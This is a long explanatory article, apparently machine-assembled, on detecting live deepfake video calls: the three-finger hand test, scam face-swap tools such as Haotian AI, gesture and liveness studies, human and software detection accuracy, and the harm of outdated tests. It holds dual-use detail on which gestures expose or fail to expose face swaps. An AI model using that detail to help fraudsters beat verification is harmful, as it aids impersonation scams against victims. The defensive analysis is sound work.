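The hand test became famous only after these masks were available. On 26 March 2026, Jim Browning, a YouTuber who investigates scams, posted a video call with a man who had offered to recover Browning's stolen cryptocurrency. The man said he worked for Global Metrix, a market research company that Browning had identified as fake. By early December the video had more than 10 million views, according to Tech Times UK's *Three-Finger Test Exposes Possible AI Deepfake During Video Call With Crypto Scammer* (2026).

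Browning asked for proof that the man was real. The man took a framed certificate off the wall and showed it to the camera. Browning then asked him to hold three fingers in front of his face. The man protested that this was too much, held up two fingers, and then held three near his collar. Browning kept asking, and eventually the man left the call.

The caller refused to take the test and never put his fingers in front of his face, so the video does not show a face swap failing it. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* nevertheless reported that the fingers "distorted and overlapped unnaturally" and that the false face slipped out of place. Readers of that article would think the test had been demonstrated successfully.

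There were other reasons to suspect a face swap. Newswav's *‘Show me three fingers’* describes flickering around the jawline and hair. *Deepfake vs. the Three-Finger Test*, from Huntress, a security company that had interviewed Browning, also mentions lips that lagged behind the voice. But Upworthy's *Man was convinced that the caller was ‘AI’* describes a face with no apparent glitch, and Tech Times UK points out that the footage does not prove the man was a deepfake.

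One viewer suggested that he was using a filter to smooth or change his face, which a hand in front of it would also have disrupted. His behaviour fits a filter and a full face swap equally well. The certificate and the fingers at his collar were safe to show because neither covered his face, which is what such software alters.

The refusal was useful to Browning, who already knew the offer was a scam, but it would have proved much less on a call from a supposed colleague.

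### Closed fingers and spread fingers

After the video spread, Ben Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender, told the news site Cybernews that the test was out of date. According to Huntress, Colman called it a once-reliable tell and said that current models, especially live ones, had already fixed the flaw. John's *Worried you're talking to an AI deepfake?* makes the milder claim that the models are getting better at adapting. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits when people stop trusting a free test. Colman may still be right, but neither account includes a test result to support the claim.

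Incognia, another company with something to sell, reached the same conclusion. In its *How deepfakes are actually getting past your defenses*, the writer says people responded to a colleague's deepfake video by saying that three fingers would stop it. The writer says the company "proved them wrong" but does not describe the trial. Incognia recommends checking whether someone has tampered with the app that sends the video.

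Joseph Cox, a reporter, tried the gestures on Haotian AI, a live face-swap program that its makers sell to scammers. For 404 Media's *HELLO BOSS*, published on 7 May 2026, Cox joined a Microsoft Teams call with a man who was using the program to wear Cox's face. The man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin, and the face swap didn't break.

Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a translation of Cox's article, reports that Haotian AI handled a hand waving in front of the face only when the fingers were together. When the man spread them, the picture warped, and when he brought his fingers close to his eyes, the eyes bulged. A likely reason is that an occlusion mask decides which pixels to replace but doesn't help the program locate facial landmarks. If a finger hides the corner of an eye, the program may put that corner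 in the wrong place and stretch the new face to fit.

The result also depended on the driver. In an earlier attempt, the driver had a differently shaped face and sat in a dim hotel room, and Cox's features looked stretched across his. The second driver, whose face was closer in shape to Cox's, produced a convincing fake over public Wi-Fi at a Starbucks.

This was one program with one well-matched driver, but it contradicts the broad version of Colman's claim, because at least one current tool sold to scammers still had the flaw. The usual wording of the advice is also too loose, because a caller asked to "put a hand in front of your face" may keep their fingers closed and show no visible glitches.

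Cox's article also gives some idea of when fraudsters could have had such a tool. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that Haotian AI's accounts had received more than $4 million since October 2023. Those accounts dealt heavily with money-laundering services. The payments do not show how many victims faced a live swap, or when the program first handled a hand properly.

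### Generators that redraw the whole picture

Haotian AI still replaces only the face. Its support staff told Cox that the driver needed a similar face shape because the software swaps only the features. Tom Cross of GetReal Security, a cybersecurity company, examined Haotian AI's files and found InSwapper, which FaceFusion also uses.

If a generator drew the whole picture, there would be no real hand for a mask to preserve. The hand test would instead measure whether the software could draw a hand that followed the movements of the person controlling it. Research systems such as PersonaLive probably cannot draw such a hand yet.

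In December 2025, a researcher whose lab runs a deepfake detection service predicted in Fortune (2025) that 2026 would bring live synthesis of "entire video-call participants" and scammers using avatars that respond to the victim. By early December 2026, there was no well-documented case of a fraudster holding a live conversation this way.

The closest evidence is an advertisement from April 2026, in which Haotian AI announced a product for passing the selfie checks that people complete when they open an account online. In the clip, a user appears to pass such a check by controlling a video of a woman, which sounds more like animating a portrait than swapping a face. But a selfie check is much easier to pass than a conversation, because it lasts a few seconds and people usually don't have to show their hands.

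### Gestures against current face swaps

In October 2026, Firc and colleagues reported the first systematic results for gestures against a tool with a ready-made occlusion mask. They recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who each completed six with their own face, six through DeepFaceLive and six through FaceFusion. The volunteers impersonated 24 people between them. DeepFaceLive ran models that its users had already trained and shared, while FaceFusion worked from four photos of each person, with its occlusion mask on.

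Each session began with two seconds of holding still. The volunteer then performed between five and nine actions in random order, with six in most sessions. These were of four kinds:

- turning or leaning the head
- changing expression, for example by smiling or raising the eyebrows
- covering an eye, the nose or the mouth with a hand
- doing two things at once, such as covering the mouth while turning left

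Software tracked 468 points on the face and 21 on each hand to check that the action had taken place. The study grew out of a master's thesis, and Drtil's (2026) poster, *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests*, gives more detail on the checks. A head movement had to exceed 30 degrees, and each action had a ten-second limit.

Firc and colleagues measured whether the actions helped by using UCF, a published passive detector that scores each frame for signs of synthesis. Its developers had not trained it on either face-swap program. When the volunteers held still, the average score for each session separated fakes from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 (95% interval 0.819 to 0.963). Averaged across all the actions, the AUC rose to 0.988 (0.966 to 1.000).

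The improvement of 0.110 had an interval of 0.032 to 0.161, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. It did not depend on the longest sessions, because the first five actions alone gave an AUC of 0.987. It also did not depend on any one volunteer, because the AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when the researchers left out each person in turn.

It is less clear that the gestures themselves caused the improvement. The detector had only two seconds of stillness but several separate stretches of movement, and averaging more footage reduces random error. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the segments were independent, averaging four still segments would raise an AUC of 0.878 to about 0.99 without any gestures. The real gain would be smaller because segments from the same call resemble one another. A fair comparison would have the volunteers sit still for as long as the gestures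 lasted.

The results for each kind of action avoid part of this problem:

| Action | DeepFaceLive, AUC | Change from holding still (95% interval) | FaceFusion with mask, AUC | Change from holding still (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | – | 0.910 | – |
| Expression | 0.871 | +0.024 (−0.079 to +0.097) | 0.924 | +0.015 (−0.054 to +0.094) |
| Head movement | 0.927 | +0.080 (−0.013 to +0.166) | 0.943 | +0.033 (−0.036 to +0.083) |
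| Hand over part of the face | 0.882 | +0.035 (−0.051 to +0.085) | 0.840 | −0.069 (−0.180 to −0.017) |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | +0.085 (−0.002 to +0.185) | 0.867 | −0.043 (−0.142 to +0.024) |

Changing expression made little difference, as one would expect from software designed to copy expressions. Head movement had the best result against FaceFusion and nearly the best against DeepFaceLive, but both intervals include zero, so the study gives only weak support for asking a caller to turn. It also doesn't show how these programs handle a full profile, since a movement of little more than 30 degrees could pass the check.

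### A hand that helped the fake

Against FaceFusion, the detector could still separate most fakes from genuine callers when the caller covered part of their face, but less well than when the caller held still (AUC of 0.840 versus 0.910).

Only this one of the eight comparisons had an interval that excluded zero. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, at least one interval would still exclude zero about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). This figure is only a rough guide because the comparisons share the same volunteers. Firc and colleagues call the result exploratory, and with six volunteers the intervals are uncertain.

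The experiment cannot confirm the obvious explanation, that the occlusion mask caused FaceFusion's drop in AUC, because Firc and colleagues never ran the program with the mask off. A hand also hides part of the synthetic face, leaving the detector less to examine, which could lower the AUC whichever mask the program used. DeepFaceLive's score rose slightly with a hand, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to treat one as a control for the other. Repeating the same FaceFusion sessions with the mask off would show how much of the drop it caused.

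Even without that run, the study shows that the old hand test had lost its strongest sign of a deepfake, a hand that disappears. In the sessions that Firc and colleagues kept, the volunteers completed every challenge, so the hand was visible enough for the software to accept it.

The two 2026 tests are consistent. Firc and colleagues asked people to cover an eye, the nose or the mouth, which they would normally do with closed fingers, and Haotian AI also handled closed fingers well. The evidence that spread fingers expose a fake comes only from Cox's call, and nobody has measured how often they do so or how often compression makes a real hand look wrong.

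### Slower reactions

Volunteers took longer with a swapped face, by a median of 1.0 second, and this delay may itself be a sign of a deepfake. Firc and colleagues timed each action from the end of the previous one until the software accepted it. Across all actions, the median was 3.1 seconds for genuine callers, 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive.

Time alone separated fake sessions from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.732 (0.635 to 0.870), and fake single actions from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.653. Hand gestures gave the strongest signal, at 0.800 (0.674 to 0.961), and with both programs the signal was clearly stronger for them than for head movements. So the gesture that FaceFusion rendered most cleanly also took it noticeably longer.

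The reason is uncertain. Processing and the virtual camera should delay every action about equally, so they do not easily explain why hands stood out. The checking software may have taken longer to recognise a hand whose image the face swap had slightly damaged, or the driver may have had to move the hand until the software accepted it. Either way, a better mask could reduce the extra time.

A person on a video call could hardly use this signal. The difference between 3.1 and 3.6 seconds is too small to notice reliably, and a nervous caller or a poor connection could add a longer delay than that. A bank could record the times automatically, but it would have to learn what is normal for its own customers and software. Firc and colleagues ran everything on one powerful computer, and their figures leave out sessions that ran out of time.

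### One real alarm in 115

The AUC of 0.988 came from a single detector. The complete system, which combined several detectors with the gesture checks, missed 2.8% of the fakes and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions. For a bank with 10 fakes among 10,000 callers, about 1 alarm in 115 would therefore be real (9.72 out of 9.72 + 1,110). That share depends heavily on how common fakes are:

| Fakes in 10,000 calls | Fakes caught | Genuine callers rejected | Alarms that are real |
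|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1,111 | 1 in 1,144 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 1,110 | 1 in 115 |
| 100 | 97 | 1,100 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 972 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

The same test is therefore much more useful on calls that are already suspicious, such as a new supplier asking for an urgent payment, than on every call a bank receives. If 10 in 10,000 calls are fake, the bank could reject no more than about one genuine caller in 1,000 for half its alarms to be real.

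The rejection rate is uncertain because it is based on four rejections in only 36 sessions. If those sessions were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 3% to 26%, and the share of alarms that are real would be between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 270. Since the sessions came from only six people, even this range is probably too narrow.

Two design features help explain the high rate. The system rejected a caller permanently after a single strong sign of synthesis, so every extra gesture gave it another chance to make a mistake. If each of six actions had a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, for example, about 11% of genuine callers would fail (1 − 0.98⁶). The researchers also set all the cut-offs in advance, using recordings of one person. Setting them on a larger and more varied group might well reduce the errors, but a looser cut-off would also let more fakes through.

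### Whether publicity kills a trick

Huntress repeats the common argument that publishing the three-finger test makes it stop working sooner, because once a trick goes viral, scammers learn which flaw to fix. Another possibility is that the tools improve anyway, because people who make face swaps want clean pictures. There is some evidence for both in the history of the hand test.

The best evidence for the first view comes from Hong Kong. In a report on police advice about fake video calls, the South China Morning Post suggested asking the caller to move a finger across their face. In March 2024, China Daily quoted Fang Yu, a researcher at the China Computer Federation, who recommended asking the caller to wave a hand in front of their face. Meanwhile, Haotian AI's makers were advertising that you could "cover your face and pinch your face, all without any flaws". Frank on Fraud's *Haotian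 AI*, apparently written in 2024, connects this promise directly to the police advice.

The advertisement shows that the sellers knew which tests their customers would face, but not that the advice led them to build anything. Haotian AI was already taking payments in October 2023, before Fang's recommendation, and Frank on Fraud gives no date for the advertisement. The program's makers had built it largely from free components, so they may have added a mask that others had developed for ordinary video editing.

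The order of events supports the second explanation. Petrov and colleagues added XSeg to DeepFaceLab before Mirsky proposed the hand test, so the test could not have prompted it. People who edit videos had their own reasons to want a mask, because a microphone, a cigarette or a strand of hair can ruin a swap just as a hand can.

Later release notes are consistent with this. VisoMasterFusion's *VisoMaster-Fusion v3.6.1*, from June 2026, lists better protection for objects in front of the face, along with steadier likeness, corrected colours and a fix for clipped tongues. Sticking out the tongue was one of the challenges in *GOTCHA*, but it never became popular advice, and the developers present the fix as part of fitting the mouth properly. The release came three months after Browning's video, so its date doesn't rule out some influence.

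The sideways turn is a rough comparison, since Metaphysic published it within a month of the hand test and Kahn's article recommended both. Free programs then gained masks that handle hands, but there is no comparable evidence that they can now produce a reliable full profile. This difference makes more sense if the outcome depended mainly on how hard each flaw was to fix and how often it spoiled an ordinary video, because publicity should have made both tricks decline at a similar rate.

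Publicity probably affects how fraudsters behave more than what developers build. A fraudster who has heard of the hand test can switch on the mask, choose a program that advertises one, or prepare an excuse for refusing the test. Publication may therefore have led fraudsters to use masks sooner, even if it had little effect on when masks became available. But keeping the test secret would have protected hardly anyone, because potential victims have to know about a trick to use it.

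Deepfake tools will probably also get better at rendering spread fingers, whether or not people keep sharing the test, because video makers want clean edges around thin objects.

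## 2021 to 2026: how well people and software detect fakes without a challenge

When nobody asks a caller to do anything unusual, the recipient can only watch and listen, or run a passive detector on the picture or sound. Researchers have tested both approaches many times, nearly always on still images or recorded clips. Untrained people do little better than guessing on most of these. Passive detectors can be almost perfect on fakes like those in their training data, but they miss far more fakes from other generators.

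### What people achieve by looking

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

| Material | Results combined | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
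| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. A second measure, the odds ratio, was 0.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 39% (0.64/1.64). The estimate therefore depends partly on how a study reports its results, but neither measure suggests that people are good at detecting fakes.

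Trying harder makes little difference to people's accuracy. Köbis and colleagues offered some participants extra money for correct answers and had others read about the harm deepfakes can do, but accuracy on recorded videos was still only 57.6%, according to *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022). *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that the participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

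No published experiment appears to have had people talk to someone using a live face swap and then say whether they noticed. Firc and colleagues ran live sessions, but software did the judging. A live conversation could make the fake easier or harder to notice. It gives the recipient more to judge, such as whether the caller knows what a real colleague would know. But the picture is small and compressed, the recipient is busy talking, and most people on a call are not looking for a fake, while participants in an experiment usually are.

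### Exceptional face recognition and misplaced confidence

Super-recognisers are people who are far better than average at recognising faces. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested whether this skill extends to AI-generated faces. They showed still images to 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people, after removing pictures with obvious flaws.

The other participants did only slightly better than chance, according to the Australian National University's summary, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). The super-recognisers beat them by 7% and a more typical sample by 15%. Participants were generally confident they could spot a fake, even when their accuracy did not justify it.

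That overconfidence may vary from person to person. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that the super-recognisers' confidence in Dunn's study rose and fell with their accuracy. They also cite a separate study of deepfake videos in which super-recognisers did no better than anyone else. A bank that hired super-recognisers to watch video calls would be relying on an advantage that researchers have found only in still images.

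Gray and colleagues tested people on faces generated by a program called StyleGAN3. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31% of the generated faces as fake, and super-recognisers 41%. When the ordinary group saw a real and a synthetic face side by side, they picked out the synthetic one 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because such programs produce unusually average faces, which seem familiar and therefore real.

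Newer generators can be easier to detect than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on still images from five generators. Before training, accuracy on single images was about 57% for StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, but 78% for GPT-5's image generator and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer programs tended to make the whole picture look too polished, which people noticed without help. StyleGAN's errors were smaller, and some of its odd skin patterns were visible only under magnification.

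The comparison probably favours StyleGAN somewhat. StyleGAN3's developers trained it on the same Flickr collection that supplied the genuine photos, so its faces would resemble those photos in framing and lighting. A fraudster could also ask GPT-5 for a less polished picture. Still, the results help explain the overconfidence. Amy Dawel, who worked on Dunn's study, told ANU that people judge their ability by popular tools such as ChatGPT, whose faces are less convincing than those of the best face generators.

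### When tips fail and practice helps

Bray and colleagues tested the kind of advice newspapers print for spotting synthetic faces. One group saw labelled examples, another read a list of typical flaws, and a third read the list and received reminders during the test. Gray and colleagues report that all three groups reached about 60% accuracy and that none did significantly better than people who received no help. An earlier study by Nightingale and Farid combined a short tutorial with feedback after every answer, and accuracy rose by about 10%.

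Gray and colleagues combined both methods in a five-minute session. Participants saw six faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a "middle tooth", judged ten more with feedback, and then saw the flaws again. Trained participants identified more of the fakes, but that alone does not show that they got better at telling real from fake, because someone who answers "fake" more often will also catch more fakes.

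The researchers therefore measured sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*H* is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and *F* is the share of genuine faces that they call fake. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 31% becomes about −0.5 and 64% becomes about 0.36. A person who cannot tell fakes from genuine faces has the same *H* and *F*, so their d′ is zero. A second score, *C* = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how strongly the person leans towards answering "real".

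Together, the two scores give z(F) = −C − d′/2. Applying this to the group averages gives a rough estimate of the false alarms:

| Group | Fakes identified | Genuine faces called fake (estimate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary ability, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 |

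The training session raised people of ordinary ability from worse than chance to about chance. They stopped seeing synthetic faces as especially real, but they also called slightly more genuine faces fake. The super-recognisers gained a real ability to detect fakes, catching many more of them without calling more genuine faces fake. Training also slowed people down. The ordinary group took a median of about 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 without it.

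The study compared different people instead of testing the same people before and after the session. Participants also took the test straight after the session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Meike Ramon, a face-processing specialist who reviewed the study, raised both points, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

Guo and colleagues used longer training that included a short video and practice questions with an explanation of each correct answer. A general version covered flaws from all five generators, while the other version covered only the flaws of the generator that the participant would face in the test.

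| Generator | Accuracy before training | Change after general training | Change after specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | +11.1 points | +10.4 points |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | +0.6 | +11.9 |

These results are for single images. Specific training helped with every generator, but general training made people worse at telling Stable Diffusion images from real ones, mainly because they began to reject genuine photos. People taught to look for mismatched earrings and strange backgrounds can find something suspicious in an ordinary photo. Specific training raised average confidence from 3.41 to 3.78 on a five-point scale, while general training barely changed it.

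A person receiving a video call does not know which program the caller might be using, so general training is the realistic comparison. The study had no untrained group that took the test twice, so some of the gains may have come from practice.

### The 2026 Australian training study

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues directed participants' attention to six qualities of the whole face instead of giving them a list of flaws to look for. Macdonald (2026) explains in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Dawel said in ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that generators are getting too good for lists of flaws, and that fraudsters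 may avoid flawed pictures anyway.

Participants had to learn from experience how these qualities related to the answer. All 45 improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled on faces they had not seen in training. On one task, finding the AI-generated face among three, average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Confidence matched accuracy only after the training. A separate control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out practice as the explanation.

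UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that a Canadian team repeated the training with new participants and found that accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour. The repetition makes the result more reliable than most from studies of 45 people.

Dawel and colleagues describe training on specific flaws as largely ineffective, but Guo and colleagues measured gains from such training, which suggests that this description is too strong. Feedback may matter more than whether people are trained to look for local flaws or to use overall impressions. Other studies support a moderate benefit from some kind of help. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% in experiments with feedback, software assistance or similar aids. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*,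 found 62.2% for faces. Somoray, Miller and Holmes, in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, describe the results of efforts to help people as mixed.

The best evidence on how long the benefit of training lasts comes from Guo and colleagues, who retested 342 of their participants after five months. None of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. The main test reused the images from the first round, which might have helped people who remembered them, but accuracy on 20 new images was similar. People who had gained little from the training may also have been less likely to return.

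Neither study shows that the skill carries over to a newer generator. Guo and colleagues showed each person images from the same generator both times, and Dawel's team has not yet tested faces from generators other than StyleGAN.

The skill looks even harder to transfer to face swaps. The Australian training works because a program that invents a face tends to make it look average. A face swap copies a particular person, including a crooked nose or uneven eyes, so a good one should look about as distinctive as the person it copies. Knowing that person well might help the recipient more than training would. Somoray and colleagues list familiarity with the person among the factors that affect detection.

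### Why software learns particular flaws

Developers usually build a passive detector by showing a neural network thousands of labelled examples and adjusting it to reduce its errors. If *p* is the probability the network assigns to an example being fake, a common measure of error is −ln(*p*) for a fake and −ln(1 − *p*) for a genuine example. A fake that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total error, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30.

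Under this formula, a network can lower its error by using any difference that separates the fake examples from the genuine ones. Suppose every fake in the training data has a slight blur at the hairline and no genuine video does. A network that responds only to the blur can bring the error close to zero, and training then changes it very little, even if the fakes have other flaws. When a new generator produces a clean hairline, the detector gives the new fakes a low score.

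Accidental differences can have the same effect. The pulse detectors that Harraq and Aldwairi tested had mostly learned which collection a video came from rather than anything about blood flow.

The process also explains why ageing detectors mostly miss fakes instead of raising more false alarms. New fakes lack the flaws that used to raise a detector's score, while genuine videos look much as they did before.

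### Detectors on fakes from the internet

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had encountered. Its 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media. The items, some real and some fake, came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven labelled them by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI.

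The table shows each detector's AUC, first on the test collections in its original publication and then on the new material. For the last column, the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Medium | Original tests | Material from 2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
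| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The paper's main result is that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, so a detector that starts at 1.00 and loses half its AUC does no better than chance. The scores in the table match the audio and image figures, but they give an average fall of about 41% for video.

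Age was not the only cause. The original tests mostly used tidy academic datasets, while the new material included dubbed speech, crowds and videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Users had submitted many of the items because they could not tell whether those items were real. The further training still raised the audio scores sharply, which suggests that much of the problem was unfamiliar material rather than a lack of detectable flaws.

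The December 2024 versions of the best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. The audio figure may be too high, because the labelling team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide whether a recording was fake. Chandra and colleagues say that human analysts should reach at least 90% accuracy, but they did not measure this. They based the figure on how often their labellers agreed with one another, excluding items that nobody could classify.

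Background music reduced the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18% and made them miss more fakes, which matters for phone calls. In *PITCH*, asking a caller to play music was one of the best challenges because the voice converter removed the music. But a fraudster who adds music after the conversion might make a passive detector less reliable.

### How quickly a fixed detector declines

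Researchers can measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated by leaving it unchanged and testing it on successively newer fakes. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) notes that many studies test detectors on generators absent from the training data, but that some of these generators may be older than those used in training. The paper instead trains detectors on older generators and tests them on newer ones, using AI-GenBench, which covers 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024.

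*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the conditions of a video call. It used DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos of people talking and gesturing. The first version of DeepSpeak, from August 2024, includes clips from FaceFusion's live mode, and the second is from April 2025.

A detector trained on the first version caught 98.7% of that version's fakes but only 64.2% of the second version's. It still accepted about 96% of the genuine videos. Its AUC fell much less, from 0.997 to 0.902, because most of the new fakes still scored higher than genuine videos, though many had dropped below the old cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would therefore catch some of the missed fakes but also flag more genuine videos.

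Richings and colleagues attribute the loss to six months of progress in deepfake technology, but about half the fakes in the second version come from programs that animate a single photo, a method that the first version did not include. One of the second version's face-swap programs, SimSwap, dates from 2020. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar programs, and only partly how fast the technology improved.

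The 2026 figures with the longest time span are for still images. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected pictures that X users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the site's fact-checking system. They used 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and as many genuine photos with misleading captions to test three specialized detectors and three general AI models that can analyse pictures.

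| System | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialized) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 14 points |
| B-Free (specialized) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 8 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 6 points |

The false alarm rate stayed roughly level but was never low. In late 2025, RINE flagged 39.3% of AI-generated images, and its overall accuracy was 54.0%. If that period contained equal numbers of AI-generated and genuine images, RINE also wrongly flagged about 31% of the genuine ones (1 + 0.393 − 2 × 0.540 = 0.313).

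These rates are the closest available measure of how long a passive detector keeps working, but they don't start from the detector's release. B-Free, which appeared in 2025, already missed most of the AI images that people posted in the second half of that year. Some of the labels are also wrong. When Chrysidis and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels, so even a perfect detector would have seemed to miss some fakes.

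*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports an even faster decline. Researchers trained detectors on generators in order of release, then tested them on later ones without further training. Within three steps, even the best approach did no better than guessing. But each step was the release of a new collection of fakes, so the result cannot be converted into months.

### Whether newer training data is enough

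The usual remedy is to keep training the detector on new fakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which describes a system from the company BitMind, argues that a detector's performance in practice depends on fresh data and a wide range of generators, not only on the network's design. BitMind has an interest in this conclusion because its system pays outside participants to supply new fakes. But the results of Chandra and colleagues also support it. After further training, the best free video detector was right 75% of the time, close to the best commercial product's 78%.

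Training a detector on recent data is not enough if the data lacks variety. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) compares three detectors, trained on collections from 2019, 2021 and 2025 respectively, on tests from the whole period. The detector trained on the 2019 collection matched or beat the others on many tests, including recent ones, because that collection contained several kinds of manipulation. A company that discards its old training data each year could therefore make its detector worse.

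Passive detectors may stay useful for longer on live calls than on pictures on X. The detector that Firc and colleagues used could separate most live fakes from genuine callers without any training on the programs that made the fakes. Live face swaps also tend to share a few free components, such as InSwapper, which may change more slowly than the image generators behind the pictures on X. Nobody has published a year-by-year test of whether detectors do last longer on live calls.

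## 2018 to 2026: the harm done by outdated advice

Outdated advice can lead people to trust a fake that passes an old test or to distrust a genuine person who fails it. Security companies mostly warn about fakes that pass, but in nearly all the known cases, people distrusted a genuine person or video.

### When a fake passes

After the three-finger video spread, Manny Ahmed, chief executive of the media-verification company OpenOrigins, said that relying on the test gives people false confidence, "which is arguably worse than no check at all". John and Huntress repeat the warning. OpenOrigins, like Reality Defender, benefits when people stop trusting a free test.

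Whether the test is worse than nothing depends on how many fakes still fail it and how much less often people confirm a request after the caller passes. Suppose that, without any test, 40 of every 100 people who receive a fraudulent call would confirm the request through another channel, and the other 60 would lose money. With the hand test, everyone whose caller fails hangs up, but only 10% of those whose caller passes confirm the request. If half the fakes fail, 50 pass and 45 people lose money, so the test helps. If only a fifth fail, 80 pass and 72 people lose money, so Ahmed is right that the test is worse than nothing. The test breaks even when a third of the fakes fail.

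The confirmation rates in this example are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. No published fraud case seems to describe a victim who asked the caller to blink, turn or show a hand, and then paid because the fake passed. The closest case is Arup, where, according to AdEx, company procedure allowed an employee to authorise a large transfer after a video call alone. That employee trusted a familiar face rather than a test. Victims may have relied on such tests without anyone recording it, so the lack of cases doesn't show that the harm is rare.

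### Genuine presidents who blinked too little

The blinking test was about six months old when people applied it to a video of a head of state. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and his government had said little about his health until the vice president announced in December that Bongo had had a stroke. On 31 December the government released a video of his New Year's address. Critics called it a deepfake, partly because he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president.

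Bongo blinked 13 times in two minutes, or 6.5 times a minute, which is below the cut-off of 10 that Li and colleagues had used to identify fakes. But people blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading, and Bongo was giving a formal address after a stroke. At the time, Farid thought something looked wrong and the detection company Deeptrace Labs did not believe the video was a deepfake, but neither was certain. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

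The blink count probably did not cause the coup attempt. Bongo had been out of sight for months, and many people already distrusted the government's account before the blink count gave them a scientific-sounding reason to do so.

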